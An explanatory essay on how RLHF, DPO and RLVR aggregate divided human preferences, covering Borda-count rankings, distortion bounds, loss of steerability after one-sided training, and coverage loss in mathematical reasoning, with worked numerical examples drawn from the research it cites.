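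Zhang and colleagues found that reward models score the two answers in a pair almost as far apart when annotators are divided as when they agree. For one model, trained on merged scores from a five-point scale, the average gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Training on each annotator's vote separately didn't solve the problem. In theory it should shrink the gap for divisive pairs, but at test time a reward model scores new answers and has to infer from the text alone how divided people would be, which is probably difficult.

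### Hidden context and the Borda count

A vote also leaves out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study this as a case of hidden context. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off. The well-off customers prefer answers that don't discuss the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. This helps most users slightly but seriously hurts students who need the grant.

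Suppose 80 customers each lose 0.1 units of value from reading about the grant and 20 each gain 1 unit. Mentioning the grant produces a total gain of 20 units and a total loss of 8, but it loses the vote 80 to 20 even though everyone votes honestly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means an answer's average win rate against the alternatives. The main step of the argument is short. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins:

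$$\sum_b \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}=\sum_b \Pr(a\text{ beats }b).$$

The left side rises with $r_a$, so the answer with more wins gets the higher reward. (This assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.)

The Borda count replaces the value a user places on an answer with that answer's rank among the alternatives, which can rule out a good compromise. Suppose answer C mentions both a painkiller and rest, and everyone finds it nearly as good as their favourite. The values in the table are invented.

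| Answer | Value to the 70 | Value to the 30 | Average value | Win rate, decisive voters | Win rate, hesitant voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: painkiller | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 70% | 61% |
| B: rest | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 30% | 27% |
| C: both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 50% | 63% |

Decisive voters always choose the answer they value more, even when the difference is small. So the seventy vote for A over C every time, and A gets the highest reward even though C has the highest average value.

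Hesitant voters choose $x$ over $y$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-s(u_x-u_y)})$, where $u$ is the value to that voter and $s$ measures how sharply choices follow values. The last column uses $s=5$. The seventy now pick A over C only 73% of the time, because they only slightly prefer it, while the thirty pick C over A 98% of the time. These rates reflect how strongly voters feel, and C ranks first. At $s=10$, A ranks first again.

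Borda counts don't always favour the majority either. Suppose developers compare A and B with two poor answers, D and E, instead of C. The seventy prefer both A and B to the poor answers. The thirty dislike pills so much that they rank A last. A wins 70% of its comparisons, while B wins 30% against A and 100% against D and E, for an average of 77%. The reward model ranks B first, even though 70 people in 100 prefer A. A supporter of A could help prevent this by voting for D over B, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences this way.

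DPO has the same problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO ranks answers by Borda count to determine which ones become more likely than under the reference model. The count depends on which alternatives the developers sampled.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the Borda order matches the order of average value when differences between users act like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. But in general, no method can recover the average-value order from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. The researchers are cautious about the alternative of giving more weight to people who care more, because catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

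They also tested the effect on a real dataset in which half the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness, with no labels to tell them apart. They gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick an assistant into giving harmful help. A model trained only on the harmlessness half preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, while a model trained on both halves preferred it 25.1% of the time.

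### One reward function for two groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove what they call an impossibility result: a single reward function cannot represent groups with different preferences. They take the policy that would be best for one group and measure how much worse the shared policy does by that group's own reward. They show that this gap is at least a constant times

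$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta)}{\beta^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and $\eta$ is its share of the population.

Some gap exists almost by definition, because one policy can't be best for two groups that want different things. In the formula, the gap grows as the group becomes more unusual or smaller. But the group's share $\eta$ enters only through $1-\eta$, which just doubles as the group shrinks from half the population to almost nobody. The theorem therefore doesn't show that very small groups fare much worse than moderately small ones.

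Experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues are consistent with this. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes, trained a single reward model on a mixture of the groups' preferences, and used it to tune Tulu2-7B, an open chat model. The last column shows how often GPT-4, judging by the minority's tastes, preferred the tuned model's answers to the original model's.

| Majority to minority | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Minority win rate over the original model |
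| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% | 52% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% | 44% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% | 48% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% | 45% |

Most of the damage occurs between ratios of 1 to 1 and 2 to 1, where the reward model's accuracy at predicting the minority's choices drops to about chance. Win rates below 50% mean that tuning left the minority slightly worse off than before, but the test used only 50 prompts, so each prompt accounts for two percentage points of the win rate.

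A minority preference can lose out even when it is compatible with the majority's. In a smaller experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for a simulated population in which 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. With a single reward, the model wrote positive reviews that were too long. MaxMin-RLHF, their method of training for whichever group is worst off, produced reviews that were both positive and short.

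### How much average welfare does RLHF lose?

Crowding out a minority could be reasonable if it made users better off on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask whether RLHF does this. They define an alignment method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. Utility is the value from 0 to 1 that a user places on an answer, and both policies must stay within the same KL divergence of the reference model. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 5 means that, in the worst case, average utility could have been five times higher.

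Their users are the hesitant voters described above. The sharpness $s$ is their Bradley–Terry temperature parameter, which they write as β. (It is unrelated to the KL coefficient, and a higher "temperature" here means less randomness.) If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}},$$

which is about 2.5 at $s=5$ and 5 at $s=10$.

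This happens because a vote can reflect only a limited strength of preference. Suppose $s=5$ and 2.5% of users value one answer at 1, while the rest value it at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The enthusiasts vote for their answer 99% of the time, and the others, who are nearly indifferent, vote against it 51% of the time. These votes balance, so every comparison is an even split and no method can identify the special answer from the results, even though its average utility is about two and a half times that of any other.

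Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, reaches this limit exactly. It trains a policy to win at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other policy that meets the KL constraint. RLHF's distortion is worse. Without a KL constraint, it is between roughly $s$ and the order of $s^2$. With one, Gölz and colleagues prove that it can grow exponentially with $s$.

Here is a version of their construction with numbers, at $s=10$:

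| Answer | Value to 9,997 users | Value to 3 users | Reference model | Comparison data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0.1 | 0 | half | rare |
| Y | 0 | 1 | half | rare |
| Z | 1 | 0 | almost never | in nearly every pair |

X and Y almost always lose to Z. Because the three enthusiasts vote for Y, it beats Z about 3.5 times in 10,000, compared with 2.7 for X, so the reward model scores Y above X. The KL limit allows the policy to shift freely between X and Y but prevents it from producing much of Z, so RLHF puts nearly all the probability on Y. The average utility is 0.0003, whereas producing X would have given 0.1.

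This failure is the reverse of a majority crowding out a minority, because the preferences of three users override those of the other 9,997. It also depends on developers comparing answers that the model almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open what happens when the comparison data match the reference model.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answer that question for RLHF with reward clipping, which caps how large a reward can be. They conclude that RLHF is a "decent utilitarian aligner" and attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch. In a representative setting, distortion grows in proportion to $sB$, apart from logarithmic factors. $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model. When the two probabilities match, distortion grows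 only in proportion to $s$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Any mismatch causes some loss, but according to the paper, the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

Oko and colleagues are largely right about exponential loss. The standard recipe, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, samples both answers in each comparison from the SFT model. That model is also the reference model, so training begins with no mismatch between the two. Developers who reuse comparisons between other models' answers have less protection. Even the best possible guarantee is modest, because a method with the optimal distortion at $s=10$ could still deliver only a fifth of the achievable utility in the worst case.

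### When one answer is right despite disagreement

A policy can have a high average value and still fail a minority. Consider a case where the only choices are A and B, 70% of users prefer A, and everyone values their favourite at 1 and the other at 0. Always giving A produces an average of 0.7. No fixed policy does better, so its distortion is 1, the best possible score, but the 30% who prefer B get nothing. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) makes the general point that a welfare guarantee for a population doesn't extend to groups within it.

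Brodkey and colleagues also show how much of the conflict comes from giving everyone the same policy. With two equally common types of user who want opposite answers, every fixed policy has an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that adapts to each user's type can reach 1. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group could have been 28% better off under its own best fixed policy when Nash learning ignored group membership, and 8% better off when training used it. Using group membership only helps if the system can identify which group a user belongs to.

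When people disagree, whether a single answer is acceptable depends partly on the subject. Coyne argues that judgments about medication doses are evidence about a fact, so disagreement among annotators usually reflects mistakes, and developers should choose annotators for their expertise. If 30% of raters think ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, a policy that matched the vote would give dangerous advice in three replies out of ten. A small β is useful here, as long as the raters who know better are in the majority.

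Coyne treats questions of offensiveness differently. On these questions, developers want to learn the community's range of views, and averaging those views loses that range. On matters of style, Coyne thinks developers may choose for themselves, since it is their product. For political controversies, Coyne recommends a representative panel with real authority over the outcome.

Such a panel could decide by majority rule. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to justify when people vote on many issues, because those who lose one vote can win another. This may or may not hold for preferences about a chat assistant. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of 60% of annotators preferring direct answers and 40% preferring careful caveats, and points out that some users will be in the minority on formality, detail and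 communication style at the same time. If each of those three preferences splits 60–40 and they are independent, 78% of users are in the minority on at least one but only 6% on all three, so the losses are fairly widely shared. If the preferences are correlated, as they might be within a culture or a profession, up to 40% of users could be in the minority on all three.

An answer like C, or a question about whether the user is willing to take a pill, can remove the need to choose, but current evaluations can discourage such replies. Zhang and colleagues found that language models used as benchmark judges tend to pick a clear winner even where people disagree, and to mark down assistants that ask a clarifying question about an ambiguous prompt.

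## Whether a model can still follow an uncommon request or viewpoint

If an assistant recommends ibuprofen by default, the thirty users who would rather avoid pills lose little as long as they can add "without medication" and get advice about water and rest. The same is true of the man on warfarin, as long as the assistant adjusts its advice when he mentions the drug. A narrow default does far more harm if these additions no longer change the answer. Steerability, a model's ability to adopt a stated viewpoint or follow an instruction that differs from its default, is therefore at least as important as the default itself.

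In principle, a model could recommend ibuprofen every time by default and still recommend something else every time a user asked for it, since a prompt that includes that request is a different prompt. But the model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training the default could also make it worse at switching.

### Training a model toward one side of a disagreement

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to take one side of a disagreement about values and then told them to take the other. Their questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options. One is whether to fix a trip's itinerary in advance or leave it open. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students checked them. Each question belongs to one of six dimensions that Geert Hofstede used to describe national cultures, such as individualism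 versus collectivism, or acceptance of hierarchy versus equal voice.

The researchers trained one copy of a model toward each end of each dimension, making twelve runs per model and method. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. All the training questions were multiple choice. For testing, they held back every question about work and family and a third of the questions on other topics.

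They measured the model's default, steerability and recognition on each test question. The default is the option the model prefers when the prompt mentions no viewpoint. To test steerability, they described one end of the dimension as a principle and told the model to answer by it, even if it would otherwise recommend something else. To test recognition, they asked the model which of the two options expresses a given view. A question counts as steerable or recognised only if the model answers correctly for both ends, so a model that always picks the trained side scores zero on steerability.

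The defaults moved first. Under SFT, all three models chose the trained side on nearly every test question within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability followed soon after. Llama-3.1's fell from 88% to 27% after 48 updates, and to under 1% by the end of three passes. The table averages its twelve runs. (The starting default is neutral by construction, because the average includes runs toward opposite ends.)

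| Llama-3.1 on test questions | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-text default (4 is neutral, 7 is fully on the trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-text steering (4 is neutral, 7 is fully on the requested side) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

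Results on work and family, which were not in the training data, were almost identical to those on familiar topics. The models had apparently learned the underlying value and not just the answers to particular questions.

The collapse is much smaller in the free-text rows, where the model answered in its own words and another AI model rated its stance. When told to take the side opposed to its training, Llama-3.1 averaged 6.28 before SFT and 5.12 after it, so it still argued for the requested side, but less strongly. On nearly every multiple-choice question, however, the same model picked the trained option whichever side the prompt requested. Since the training data were all multiple choice, part of the collapse is probably specific to that format. Few people phrase their requests to a chat assistant as a choice between A and B, so the free-text result better reflects what they would experience.

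DPO provides the clearest evidence that the strength of training matters. GPT-4.1 mini's default moved almost entirely to the trained side at every β, but its steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. The result at β = 2 is encouraging because a model with a nearly one-sided default could still do what users asked.

The RLHF results are harder to interpret. On multiple-choice questions, the model's default answer was on the trained side 52% of the time at β = 0.2, 69% at β = 0.05, and 86 to 96% at β = 0.02 and below. Steerability declined at every setting, and faster when β was smaller. But in free text, the loss of steerability depended on how long training lasted, and the runs with a strong penalty (high β) ended up least steerable, averaging 4.31 at β = 0.1 compared with 5.38 at β = 0.001.

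A side effect of the setup may explain this. Dierking and colleagues calculated the reward and the penalty from the probabilities of the two options alone, rescaled to sum to one, so nothing in the objective kept the model answering with either option. At β = 0.1, the trained models gave the two answer letters only 13% of their probability, down from more than 90% before training. This drop looks more like general damage than a preference for one side.

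The researchers also weakened the majority by making the preference data favour the other side on a random quarter of the questions. The reward models still scored the majority side higher almost everywhere, and at β = 0.001 the default took that side 93% of the time, about as often as with unanimous data. With a 55–45 split, it did so 70% of the time.

These effects can also occur without a mode-seeking objective. SFT has a mass-covering loss, but it still removed nearly all multiple-choice steerability because every example in a given run took the same side.

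### Failing to recognise a view or declining to adopt it

A model that ignores an instruction to take a collectivist view may be unable to tell which option is collectivist, or it may be able to tell and pick the other option anyway. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures, and use the recognition test to try to separate them. On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. On a smaller set, the model recognized the requested view but did not follow the instruction.

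They then tried to repair recognition directly. They took the Llama-3.1 models that had lost nearly all their steerability and trained them on recognition questions with correct answers for both sides, without ever telling them to adopt a view. After a small number of updates, recognition and steerability were both above 90%, and the default mostly stayed where the earlier training had put it. Steerability recovered to at least 77% in every run. The default was less consistent, and in one of the twelve runs it stayed on the trained side for only 35% of questions.

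This repair takes few resources, but it doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the lost steerability. The researchers point out that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so training on one may simply improve performance on the other.

The design of the recognition test is another reason to doubt that "can't" is the right word. Its prompt shows the same two options as the training prompt, so a model with a habit of picking the trained option, whatever the question, would fail even if it understood both views. The free-text answers suggest that something like this happened, since a model that can argue for a view presumably still has some representation of it. The speed of the repair, which also worked on topics left out of the repair data, suggests the same.

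A replication on political survey questions loosens the link between recognition and steerability further. The researchers chose Pew questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans have opposite majorities, and trained Llama-3.1 toward one group or the other. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then brought both to about 65%, well above where they had started, and left the default on the trained side for 90% of questions. The repair seems to work whether or not the diagnosis is right. (The paper also proposes a way to widen the default itself, called stance-distribution matching.)

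Dierking and colleagues deliberately made their training one-sided to isolate its effect, and say that it isn't meant to represent deployed models, whose training combines many objectives and values. They also ran each configuration only once. For released models, they cite earlier work by Sorensen and colleagues, who found instruction-tuned models less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks. That comparison is closer to the models people use, but it doesn't show which part of post-training caused the difference.

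Training a model to resist contradictory prompts can also make it ignore legitimate requests. In *The Culture Within* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep to a country's customs when the prompt asserted a contradictory norm. The model then tended to recommend the custom even when someone in the scenario had asked for an exception, such as a host asking a guest to keep their shoes on. After the researchers added 4,491 examples of such requests to the training data, the model followed all 500 test requests. It also mentioned the usual custom in 99% of its answers, which is arguably the ideal response.

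### Answering as people from fourteen countries

Developers can narrow a model by trying to make it represent more people. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on answers to the World Values Survey from 14 countries. Each prompt described a person by country, region, sex, age, education, social class and marital status, and told the model to answer one of 31 questions from that person's perspective. The task tests steerability as well as cultural knowledge, since a steerable model should change its answers when the persona changes.

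The researchers used two scores, both out of 100. Alignment measures how closely the model's answers match those of the real respondents, with partial credit for near misses on ordered scales. Diversity measures how much answers differ between personas from different countries, and real respondents score 37.9. SFT raised alignment in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but lowered diversity from between 17.5 and 31.2 to between 3.9 and 10.0. In a second version, which left out training data from the United States and Australia, diversity fell to between 0.5 and 10.6.

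The comparison with real people exaggerates the loss because the researchers used greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable answer. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 70% in another would answer yes to a question. If we pick one person at random from each country, they disagree 46% of the time. A model that had learned both percentages exactly would answer yes for both countries under greedy decoding, so its diversity score would be zero.

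The untuned models also used greedy decoding, so the before-and-after comparison is fairer. Even so, some of the drop in diversity could be an improvement. If an untuned model's top answer varied between personas for poor reasons, the model would lose diversity by learning that the same answer is the most common for nearly every persona. And in experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, SFT on the same survey brought variety within groups close to the human level.

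But decoding can't explain everything. If the tuned models had learned the right percentages, greedy decoding would nearly always produce the most common human answer. The tuned Gemma-2 averaged only about 1.07 different answers per question across the personas, so it almost always gave every persona the same answer, but its answers matched the most common human one only 48% of the time. The other models matched it 52% to 58% of the time. Zhang, Xu and Zhang describe the models as anchoring to the majority, which is true of some questions but evidently not of many others.

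In one of the researchers' own examples, about 54% of respondents said they trust people of other nationalities "somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models always answered "do not trust very much". The researchers see this as a retreat to a cautious option in the middle of the scale. But because more than half of respondents chose "somewhat", it was also the median answer, and would have been closer to the respondents on average.

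The evidence on minorities within countries is mixed. For the group of Nigerian respondents whom the models matched worst, ordinary SFT lowered alignment in three models and raised it in the other three. Qwen2.5 had the largest drop, from 51.5 to 37.6. All six models got worse for this group when trained without the American and Australian data, even though the Nigerian data remained.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang studied only SFT, so their results don't isolate the effect of mode-seeking. They acknowledge this limitation and note that preference tuning and reinforcement learning might behave differently.

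### Instructions that go against training habits

Some uncommon requests don't involve values, such as asking for ten pieces of fitness advice with no list and no paragraph breaks, or for code with no comments. For *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues (2025) looked for conventions in common SFT datasets and wrote instructions that break them. They collected 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. One type gives the model ten easy questions and tells it to get exactly five wrong.

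OpenAI's o3 had the highest score in English, at 75.7%, followed by o3-mini at 74.7% and GPT-5 at 73.7%. The lowest scores were 34.4% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 30.4% for Qwen3-30B-Instruct. A model could follow ordinary instructions well and still do badly on this test. Qwen3-235B-Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval, the standard test, but fifteenth here.

Models that reason before answering usually did better. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2% in English, compared with 40.3% for the ordinary version, and in Chinese the gap was 27 points. But reasoning hurt on questions with a hidden flaw, such as a multiple-choice arithmetic problem where none of the options is correct. In English, the ordinary version dealt with the flaw 35% of the time, while the reasoning version did so only 6% of the time.

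*Inverse IFEval* attributes the failures to habits from SFT. This is plausible, but the benchmark compares finished models rather than training stages, so it can't separate the effects of SFT from those of later reinforcement learning. The habits also seem to differ between developers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was one of the best at unusual formatting, with 72% in English, but scored only 33% when the task was to give some wrong answers. A developer might well have deliberately trained a model not to give wrong answers.

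A model may score low on an unusual request because it answered the familiar one instead, or because it tried to follow the unusual one and made a mistake. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) distinguishes these cases in small models by pairing the same input with a normal instruction and an altered one. If the model gives the normal task's correct answer under the altered instruction, it has fallen back on the usual task.

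### Newer and larger models

Newer models still break instructions that go against their habits, although less often. On Inverse IFEval, a benchmark ByteDance helped create, ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) reports 80.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 75.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. ByteDance's own Seed1.8 scored 80.3, GPT-5 78.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 70.2. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports 80.9 for Gemini 3 Flash. Small differences mean little, because GPT-5 scored about four points lower in the benchmark's original paper, averaging about 75 across the two languages.

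Within a family, larger models do better. Qwen3-235B beat Qwen3-30B in English by 5 points with reasoning and by 10 without it, and Seed2.0 Lite scored 77.1, compared with 69.3 for the smaller Seed2.0 Mini. Training seems to matter more than size when comparing models from different families.

*ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether each model can reverse its own formatting habits on request. The model first answers a question that has no formatting instructions. It is then asked to reverse features of that answer, for example by dropping bullet points if it used them. Each instruction combines three formatting demands, and a reversal counts only if the model succeeds at it in every instruction that asks for it. The ten models scored between 34% and 65%. Qwen3.6-27B scored 47.8%, ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 44.8%.

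Kimi K3 did best, following 80% of single reversals, 64% of pairs and 50% of triples. If each reversal succeeded independently 80% of the time, we would expect about 64% for pairs and 51% for triples. Asking for several unusual things at once therefore seems to add little difficulty beyond the extra chances to fail. The scores understate everyday performance, because Gao and colleagues discarded the instructions that were easiest for models. They also cover only reversals, so they can't show by themselves that reversals are harder than other formatting instructions.

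*MultiVerse* (2026) tests agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Annotators added behavioural instructions to tasks that a reference model could otherwise solve. The models most often broke instructions about what to say and how to format it, when to ask for clarification, and which procedures to follow. GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1% of the instructions about clarification, the lowest rate of any model. It will nearly always ask questions before acting if a user tells it to, even if its default is to act without asking.

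## How training on common prompts changes answers to rare ones

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so each update on a common prompt also changes the answers to rare ones, including prompts that never appear in training. These changes can make the answers better or worse, depending on how the rare prompts relate to the common ones. Experimental results on this appear to conflict, partly because the experiments measured different things.

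### How one update spreads

Suppose a model samples answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and reinforcement learning makes one small update based on it. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, show that the log-probability of another answer $y'$ to another prompt $x'$ then changes by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\approx\eta\,A(x,y)\,K,\qquad K=\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y'\mid x').$$

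Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. $A(x,y)$ is the advantage, which is positive if the sampled answer scored better than usual for its prompt and negative if it scored worse. θ is the set of all the model's weights, and each gradient lists how an answer's log-probability responds to a small change in each weight. $K$ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and sums the results. It is positive if the changes that make $y$ more likely also make $y'$ more likely, negative if they make $y'$ less likely, and zero if the two answers depend on separate weights.

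In this example, the man on warfarin mentions the drug in his prompt this time. A hypothetical model has two possible answers, ibuprofen and paracetamol, and two weights, $w$ and $v$. The log-odds of ibuprofen are $w$ on the plain headache question and $w+v$ on the warfarin prompt, so $v$ is the effect of mentioning the drug. At first $w=0$ and $v=-2$, so the model recommends ibuprofen half the time on the plain question and paracetamol, the correct answer, 88% of the time on the warfarin prompt.

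Suppose the model samples "ibuprofen" for the plain question, the answer gets an advantage of 1, and η = 0.1. The gradient of that answer's log-probability is (0.5, 0). The gradient for paracetamol on the warfarin prompt is (−0.12, −0.12), so $K$ is about −0.06 and paracetamol's log-probability falls by about 0.006. Its probability drops from 88.1% to about 87.5%. After enough such updates, $w$ reaches 3, and the model recommends ibuprofen 95% of the time on the plain question. On the warfarin prompt, the probability of the correct answer, paracetamol, has fallen to 27%, although training never included that prompt.

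Including the warfarin prompt occasionally in training barely helps. If one training prompt in a hundred mentions warfarin and the model follows the exact gradient of average reward, the probability of the correct answer is 28% instead of 27% at the same point in training. It falls to about 1% by the time the model answers the plain question with ibuprofen 99.9% of the time. If the two prompts are equally common, the probability only dips from 88% to 87% before it starts to rise. The model has enough weights to answer both prompts correctly and would eventually do so, but updates from the common prompt arrive much faster.

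The same updates improve answers to a rare prompt when its best answer is the same as the common prompt's. If ibuprofen is also the right answer to a headache question in African American English, and its log-odds there are $w-1$, its probability rises from 27% to 88%. For a real dialect, the size of the improvement depends on how much the gradients for the common and rare prompts overlap.

A model with two weights exaggerates the effect, because everything the prompts have in common goes through $w$. The formula also covers only one small step, though it seems to be a reasonable guide to longer training, at least for RLVR. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) compared released models with first-order approximations built from their starting points. The KL divergence between the model and its approximation was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four RLVR models, compared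 with 12.7 and 17.9 for two SFT models.

### Higher accuracy and lower coverage in mathematics

Nguyen and colleagues looked for harmful spillover in mathematics. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, as well as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with GRPO on about 40,000 problems for 500 steps, sampling eight answers to each problem. They tracked ordinary accuracy and Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Researchers use Pass@k to measure coverage, the range of problems a model can solve at all. For a problem the model solves with probability $p$, Pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, so Pass@256 is high even for a problem the model solves once in a hundred tries.

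On four benchmarks, average accuracy rose throughout training. Pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling.

The researchers attribute the decline to negative interference, meaning that learning to solve some problems makes correct solutions to others less likely. They collected solutions from the base model and tracked their log-probabilities during training. The correct ones became steadily less likely, and larger declines between two checkpoints went with larger losses in Pass@128. The link with Pass@128 is more persuasive than the log-probabilities alone, which are weak evidence because a particular correct solution also becomes less likely when the model switches to a different correct one.

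*ReSI-Math* (2026) provides more direct evidence. When a model relearned one ability by training on a single problem at a time, it sometimes partly or temporarily lost others it had learned earlier.

Nguyen and colleagues also describe a "winner-take-all" effect, in which training mostly improves problems the model could already solve. On-policy sampling explains much of it. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight samples fail in 92% of attempts. GRPO compares the samples with one another, so when all of them fail the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. For a problem solved half the time, all eight samples get the same result less than 1% of the time. Problems that are already fairly easy therefore supply most of the updates, and these updates spread to everything else. (GRPO offsets this a little, because it divides by the spread of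 the rewards. One success in eight gets an advantage of about 2.5, compared with 0.9 when half succeed.)

Training mostly helped on problems where the base model already gave correct solutions a high probability. It tended to make correct solutions even less likely when they had been unlikely before training.

Training can worsen answers to unusual prompts by replacing a method that suits them with one that works better on the training prompts. Qwen2.5-Math initially solved some problems by writing Python code and others by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, and by the end of training the model used it almost exclusively, even on the Minerva benchmark, where code had been more accurate at first.

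### Training only on what the model gets wrong

Nguyen and colleagues propose a remedy called SELF. It generates the model's greedy answer to each problem and trains on the problem only if that answer is wrong. It also adds a small forward-KL term, an SFT loss on the base model's own answers, which penalises the policy for forgetting them. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model and training | Math500, one try | Math500, 256 tries | Minerva, one try | Minerva, 256 tries |
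| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B, base | 58.8 | 95.6 | 16.8 | 70.7 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 72.7 | 95.0 | 24.0 | 65.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SELF | 71.0 | 96.0 | 23.1 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 7B, base | 59.7 | 96.0 | 11.6 | 66.9 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 80.4 | 92.8 | 29.4 | 60.7 |
| Qwen 7B, SELF | 79.8 | 97.8 | 30.4 | 71.7 |
| Llama 3B, base | 26.6 | 91.4 | 8.3 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3B, GRPO | 54.1 | 88.2 | 15.8 | 50.7 |
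| Llama 3B, SELF | 52.1 | 91.0 | 17.0 | 57.4 |

With 256 tries, GRPO did worse than the base model in five of the six comparisons. SELF beat GRPO in all six and the base model in four, and its single-try accuracy was never more than two points below GRPO's. SELF also takes little extra computing time, because it skips updates on the problems the model gets right.

SELF changes two things at once, so we can't tell from these results whether the filter or the forward-KL term is responsible. Later experiments suggest that the filter matters. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with ordinary GRPO on different parts of one dataset. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the base model's Pass@128 was 68.8%. It fell to 66.4% after training on easy problems and to 67.9% after training on the whole dataset, but rose to 69.9% after training on hard problems. Much longer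 training on the hard problems lowered coverage, because the model began to forget the easy ones.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of maths problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, single-try accuracy on two harder benchmarks went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%. Most of this training was wasted on problems the model could already solve. Stopping after the fifth pass would have kept the higher Pass@256 and given up only 0.4 percentage points of single-try accuracy.

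Nguyen and colleagues also argue that the usual KL penalty can't prevent the loss, because reverse KL is mode-seeking. They didn't test this, since their GRPO runs had no KL penalty. A large enough penalty weight β should limit the loss, though it would also limit the gains.

### Which problems a model loses

A more careful analysis, *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026), suggests that the loss of coverage is real but often small, and that it varies across hard problems. Yang tested whether apparent losses were statistically reliable. On 1,060 new competition problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters reliably beat their base model with one try but reliably lost to it with many. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no reliable loss. This conflicts with Nguyen and colleagues' claim that larger models lose more coverage, which rests on comparing two sizes of Qwen.

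RLVR could have very different effects on problems that were equally hard for the base model. The base model solved each of two problems from a 2024 competition in 14 of 128 attempts. After RLVR, it solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

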